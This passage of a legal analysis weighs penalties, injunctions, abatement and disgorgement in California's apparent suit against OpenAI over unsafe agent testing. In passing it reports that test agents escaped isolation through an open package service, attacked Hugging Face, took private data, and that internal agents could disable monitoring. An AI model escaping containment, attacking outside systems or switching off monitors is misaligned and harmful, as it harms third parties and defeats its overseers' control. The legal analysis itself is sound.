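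OpenAI's size favours the state. Florida's complaint put the company's valuation at more than $850 billion in June 2026. The statute mentions net worth, which could be far lower on paper than a valuation based on what investors think the company is worth. OpenAI could still presumably afford any of the testing totals. The $200,000 maximum for 80 incidents is about one four-millionth of its valuation.

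A judge who wants the penalty to deter OpenAI cannot raise the rate above $2,500 per violation, however rich the company is, and can impose a much larger penalty only by accepting a larger count. The state will probably argue that a penalty based on a few dozen incidents would be meaningless to OpenAI. The company can reply that the legislature set the ceiling and that a defendant's wealth does not increase the number of violations.

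### A plausible range, and Florida's higher rate

Florida is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, not over escaped agents, and is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Comparing that maximum with California's shows how much the total depends on the statute. The table multiplies the same violation counts by each state's maximum and by the average penalties per violation in the Ashford University and Johnson & Johnson cases.

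| Count | At $18 (Ashford) | At $1,250 (Johnson & Johnson) | At $2,500 (California's maximum) | At $10,000 (Florida's maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 incidents | $1,440 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 17,600 actions | $316,800 | $22 million | $44 million | $176 million |
| 100,000 visitors | $1.8 million | $125 million | $250 million | $1 billion |
| 1 million users | $18 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

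For the testing claim alone, a penalty between about $100,000 and a few million dollars seems most likely. A judge could reach that range by penalising the incidents heavily or by counting thousands of actions at a low rate. The full $44 million is possible, but the judge would have to count each action as a separate violation, which is doubtful, and impose the maximum penalty for every one.

The deception claim is harder to predict. Penalties could be zero if the state finds no misleading statement, or tens of millions of dollars if it finds a specific one that reached a large, well-documented audience. A penalty of $2.5 billion would be about eight times the $302 million upheld on appeal in the Johnson & Johnson case, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that it was excessive.

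Even the largest testing total, $44 million, would be only about a day and a half of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Florida alleges that OpenAI earns "millions of dollars" a year from users in that state, which is too vague to compare with a penalty. A multibillion-dollar deception penalty could take a substantial part of a year's revenue, and its effect on OpenAI would depend on the company's spending as well as its revenue.

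Florida's rate applies only to wilful violations, but according to its complaint, a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness could be enough. California does not require carelessness for a UCL penalty, though its maximum rate is a quarter of Florida's. Florida also seeks damages, including punitive damages, so OpenAI could owe more there than the penalties. Florida has also sued Altman personally.

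The comparison could help Bonta if OpenAI argues that its penalty is excessive, because California courts consider the penalties allowed under similar statutes. He could point out that another large state allows four times as much per violation. OpenAI would answer that comparing the two states' rates is of little use unless their courts count violations in the same way.

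## Injunction, abatement and disgorgement

Bonta also wants a judge to control OpenAI's future conduct and take away any profit it made from the alleged violations. For the testing claim, these orders could affect the company more than the penalties, which would probably total a few million dollars at most.

### What an injunction could require

Under *Section 17203* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023), a court may issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition". The court can also make any orders that "may be necessary to prevent" the unfair practice, including appointing a receiver to take over property or a business on its behalf. That would be an extreme step, and a judge who wanted supervision would more likely appoint an outside expert to check OpenAI's tests.

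The order must be clear enough for OpenAI to know in advance what would violate it, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. California courts generally refuse to order a defendant simply to obey the law. An order to "test safely" would be similarly vague, since specialists disagree about what is safe. The judge would also have to keep the order proportionate to the proven violations, so evidence about cybersecurity tests would not justify halting all of OpenAI's research.

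Bonta is not known to have proposed detailed terms. EconoTimes reports only that he wants the court to stop the alleged nuisance. According to Lecher's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), he wants OpenAI to change its business practices. One reason for the lack of detail may be that the state does not yet know what to ask for. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI has stonewalled the office's efforts "to determine appropriate fixes".

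The table lists points that an enforceable order on agent testing would probably have to settle. They are examples based on this summer's events, not requests by the state.

| Subject | What the order would have to define | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | Which models and tasks are dangerous enough | Most of the July activity came from a model OpenAI never meant to release |
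| Isolation | Which connections to other computers may stay open | The agents got out through a package service that OpenAI had left open |
| Monitoring | Which tests a monitor must cover, and how fast staff must respond | OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning did not cover the July test |
| Stopping a test | Which warning signs require a halt, and who decides | In June the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop |
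| Reporting | What counts as a loss-of-control incident, and the deadline for telling the state | OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but told the state of more than 80 |

Isolation would be the easiest of these to write into an order and check, because a connection is either open or closed. Monitoring is harder, because a monitor can run on every test and still miss the misbehaviour. An order requiring "effective" monitoring would soon have the parties back in court arguing about what works. A judge could instead make OpenAI show an outside expert how often its monitor catches misbehaviour that testers have planted.

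An order against deception would be simpler. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI from claiming that it monitors its tests unless it monitors all of them.

A reporting duty would suit a plaintiff who complains of missing information. In a UCL case about vaping products, a court approved a preliminary injunction that required the seller to produce a compliance report every 90 days. That interval would be too long for AI agents, because the log of the Hugging Face attack covers less than five days.

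A preliminary injunction applies until trial. One against OpenAI could matter a great deal because these cases are slow. The attorney general sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, for example, and the appeal court ruled in 2022. When a prosecutor is reasonably likely to win under a statute that provides for injunctions, California courts presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption by showing that the order would gravely harm it. Bonta is not known to have asked for a preliminary injunction.

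### The penalty for breaking an injunction

Under *Section 17207* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023), anyone who intentionally violates a UCL injunction owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The state would have to bring a new civil action for the penalty, which would take precedence over most other civil cases. In setting the amount, the judge must consider the harm, how long the conduct lasted, the defendant's net worth and "any corrective action." A single violation that continued for a year would cost OpenAI at most $2.19 million, so the company may worry more about being held in contempt.

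The state should draft the order with the word "intentionally" in mind. If the order barred agents from ever reaching an outside system, an escape that nobody at OpenAI wanted might not count as an intentional violation. If the order instead required a monitor on every test, a manager who knowingly started a test without one would have broken it. The state would therefore do better to regulate people's decisions, which would also avoid another argument about whether an agent's actions are OpenAI's own.

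### Abatement

Abatement is a remedy for the nuisance claim. The judge orders the defendant to end a harmful condition, rather than forbidding a business practice as in a UCL injunction, and can make the defendant pay for the work, as the lead paint companies had to.

To get the injunction, the state must prove a violation of at least one UCL prong and show that an order is necessary to prevent further violations. To get abatement, it must prove the elements of a public nuisance, including a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and show that there is still something to abate. Abatement is harder to obtain but could cost OpenAI more.

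The paint companies had stopped promoting lead paint for indoor use decades before the trial, but the paint was still on the walls. An AI test leaves much less behind, so once OpenAI stops a dangerous test, an abatement order adds little to an injunction. The exceptions would be things that agents left in other people's systems, such as harmful packages in a code library, unwanted edits to a wiki or stolen passwords that still work. If any remain, a judge could order OpenAI to find and remove them, or to pay the affected organisations to do so.

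Bonta's complaint that the public must "bear the cost of protecting themselves" suggests a larger remedy, perhaps a fund for cyber defence. OpenAI would have a good objection, because businesses need the same defences against human hackers, and the state would struggle to work out OpenAI's share of the cost. Such a fund also could not repay Hugging Face for its clean-up, since abatement deals with continuing hazards and does not compensate victims for past harm.

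The $6,000 penalty applies only to violations of injunctions issued under section 17203, so the state has a reason to seek a UCL injunction even if it also wins an abatement order.

### Restitution

Section 17203 also lets a judge order a defendant to return to people any money or property it may have acquired through unfair competition. The Supreme Court of California has held that a plaintiff can seek restitution without also seeking an injunction. Bonta could therefore still seek restitution if the judge decided that OpenAI's new safeguards made an injunction unnecessary.

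Restitution returns only what the defendant received, and none of the money Hugging Face spent dealing with the attack went to OpenAI. The agents did obtain some private data, and a judge could order OpenAI to delete any copies it still has, but that would not cover Hugging Face's costs.

Paying customers are better candidates for repayment, at least under the deception claim. A business that bought access to OpenAI's agents after a false assurance about testing might recover part of the price. Because the business received a working service, a court would normally subtract the value of that service from the price. If the business paid $100,000 for a service that would have been worth $95,000 without the assurance, it would get back $5,000. The state would need evidence of that difference, such as what buyers pay for similar products with better security.

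### Disgorgement

For years, California courts did not let the attorney general use the UCL to take profits beyond what a defendant owed its victims. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Assemblymember Maienschein Announce Bill to Compensate Victims* pointed out that the attorneys general of New York and Arizona could already obtain such disgorgement. It gave the example of a company that had closed and gone bankrupt. Bonta's office had secured $7 million in debt relief for more than 4,000 Californians, but the company had too little money left to repay all its victims.

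The legislature then added *§ 12527.6* to the California Government Code (2023). A draft of the bill would have let the attorney general "obtain" disgorgement (California Legislature, 2023), but the final version lets the court "award" it, which makes it clearer that the judge decides. Under the section, the judge must also take into account any civil penalties and restitution, so Bonta can't expect the full amount of all three.

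Disgorged money goes into the Victims of Consumer Fraud Restitution Fund. Once the legislature releases it, the attorney general can use it to pay people who were owed restitution by a defendant in another consumer case but never received it. OpenAI's profits could end up with the victims of an unrelated bankrupt company while Hugging Face received nothing, because the purpose of disgorgement is to take away the wrongdoer's gain, regardless of who suffered the loss.

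This power applies only in cases the attorney general brings, so the nonprofits suing OpenAI and four other developers cannot use it. It covers the July tests, which took place well after the legislature created it. OpenAI would have stronger grounds to object if the state also sought profits from safety statements made before the power existed.

### What did OpenAI gain from unsafe testing?

The research model behind most of the July activity was never for sale, so it earned no revenue that the state could claim. OpenAI's clearest gain is the money it saved by not isolating and monitoring its tests properly. It has since started paying for much of that isolation and monitoring, so the state could use the company's accounts to estimate what they would have cost before July.

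Suppose that adequate precautions would have cost $3 million. Having to give up that saving would cost OpenAI 15 times the $200,000 maximum penalty for 80 incidents, and would remove the financial reason for skipping precautions. OpenAI could argue that a saving is not a profit, particularly if it spends more than it earns overall. The Government Code section does not define disgorgement, so the question is open. The state has the stronger argument in principle, because a company that avoids a necessary expense is better off by that amount even in a year when it loses money.

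The state could also try to prove that careless testing let OpenAI release products sooner. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June, so the July test cannot have sped up that preview. For earlier tests or later releases, the state would need internal schedules showing that proper containment would have delayed a launch, and an estimate of the profit from the extra days. Valuing what OpenAI learned from the tests about building later models would be even harder, because a new model draws on many experiments.

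Under the deception claim, the profit would be easier to trace if OpenAI had won a particular contract by giving a false answer in a security questionnaire. But if the judge had already ordered OpenAI to refund part of the price, that refund would reduce any disgorgement.

### OpenAI's changes since July

OpenAI announced tighter isolation and extra monitoring in August. In a statement that Lecher quotes, it also promised stricter alignment requirements "throughout a model's lifecycle" and closer control over access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pusateri told Boone that the company had also created a framework to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals.

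In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had paused training from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause also covered evaluations.

OpenAI also set out new rules in that document. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

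These rules address much of what went wrong in July, but they leave some gaps. The 35 seconds run from when someone orders a halt, and in June staff were advised not to stop the test. The internet rule, as OpenAI describes it, is about training, but ExploitGym was an evaluation. The state will want to know whether evaluations now run under the same restriction.

### Would a court still see a need for an order?

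Because section 17203 covers anyone who "has engaged" in unfair competition, OpenAI cannot avoid an injunction just by showing that the July test is over. But the injunction must still be necessary to prevent unfair competition, and California courts generally won't issue one against a completed wrong unless the defendant will probably repeat it.

Judges tend to be suspicious of a defendant who reforms only after being caught. They also consider whether the defendant accepts that it did wrong and how easily it could resume the conduct. OpenAI has a respectable record on the first two points. It announced its first changes in August, before Bonta announced his investigation, and conceded that the incident should never have happened. The third point favours the state, because OpenAI can drop its own rules at any time and might be tempted to if a competitor pulled ahead.

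The September incident is probably the state's best evidence of a continuing risk. A research model got onto the internet about a month after OpenAI promised to restrict access. OpenAI can reply that this time it stopped its most capable models for over a week, as a working safety system should. But that reply is less convincing because OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

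Bonta also argues that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full extent of the incidents. This lack of information makes it hard for OpenAI to show that it has fixed the problem, and it supports an order for reporting or outside inspection more than detailed testing rules. It does not prove that the incidents will recur, and a judge cannot ban conduct that the state is unable to describe. OpenAI could weaken the argument by handing over the missing details.

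OpenAI's best practical objection is that AI changes quickly, so an order written around today's methods could stop the company from adopting better ones. A judge can partly address this by specifying results instead of techniques, and California courts can modify an injunction when the facts change. But going back to court takes time, and the company might need to change a test within days.

In the private suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI allege that the developers do not understand their systems well enough to protect the public from them. If so, a better sandbox might not be enough, and only a halt would remove the danger. That is awkward for Bonta, because his case assumes that OpenAI could test dangerous models safely if it took proper care. Further evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards keep failing would help him justify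 an order, but it would also make it harder to write one that works without stopping the tests.

The two sides could avoid much of this by settling. Companies often accept an injunction without admitting that they broke the law, and OpenAI's November rules would be an obvious first draft of one. OpenAI says it already follows them, so it would mainly lose the freedom to relax them without the court's permission.
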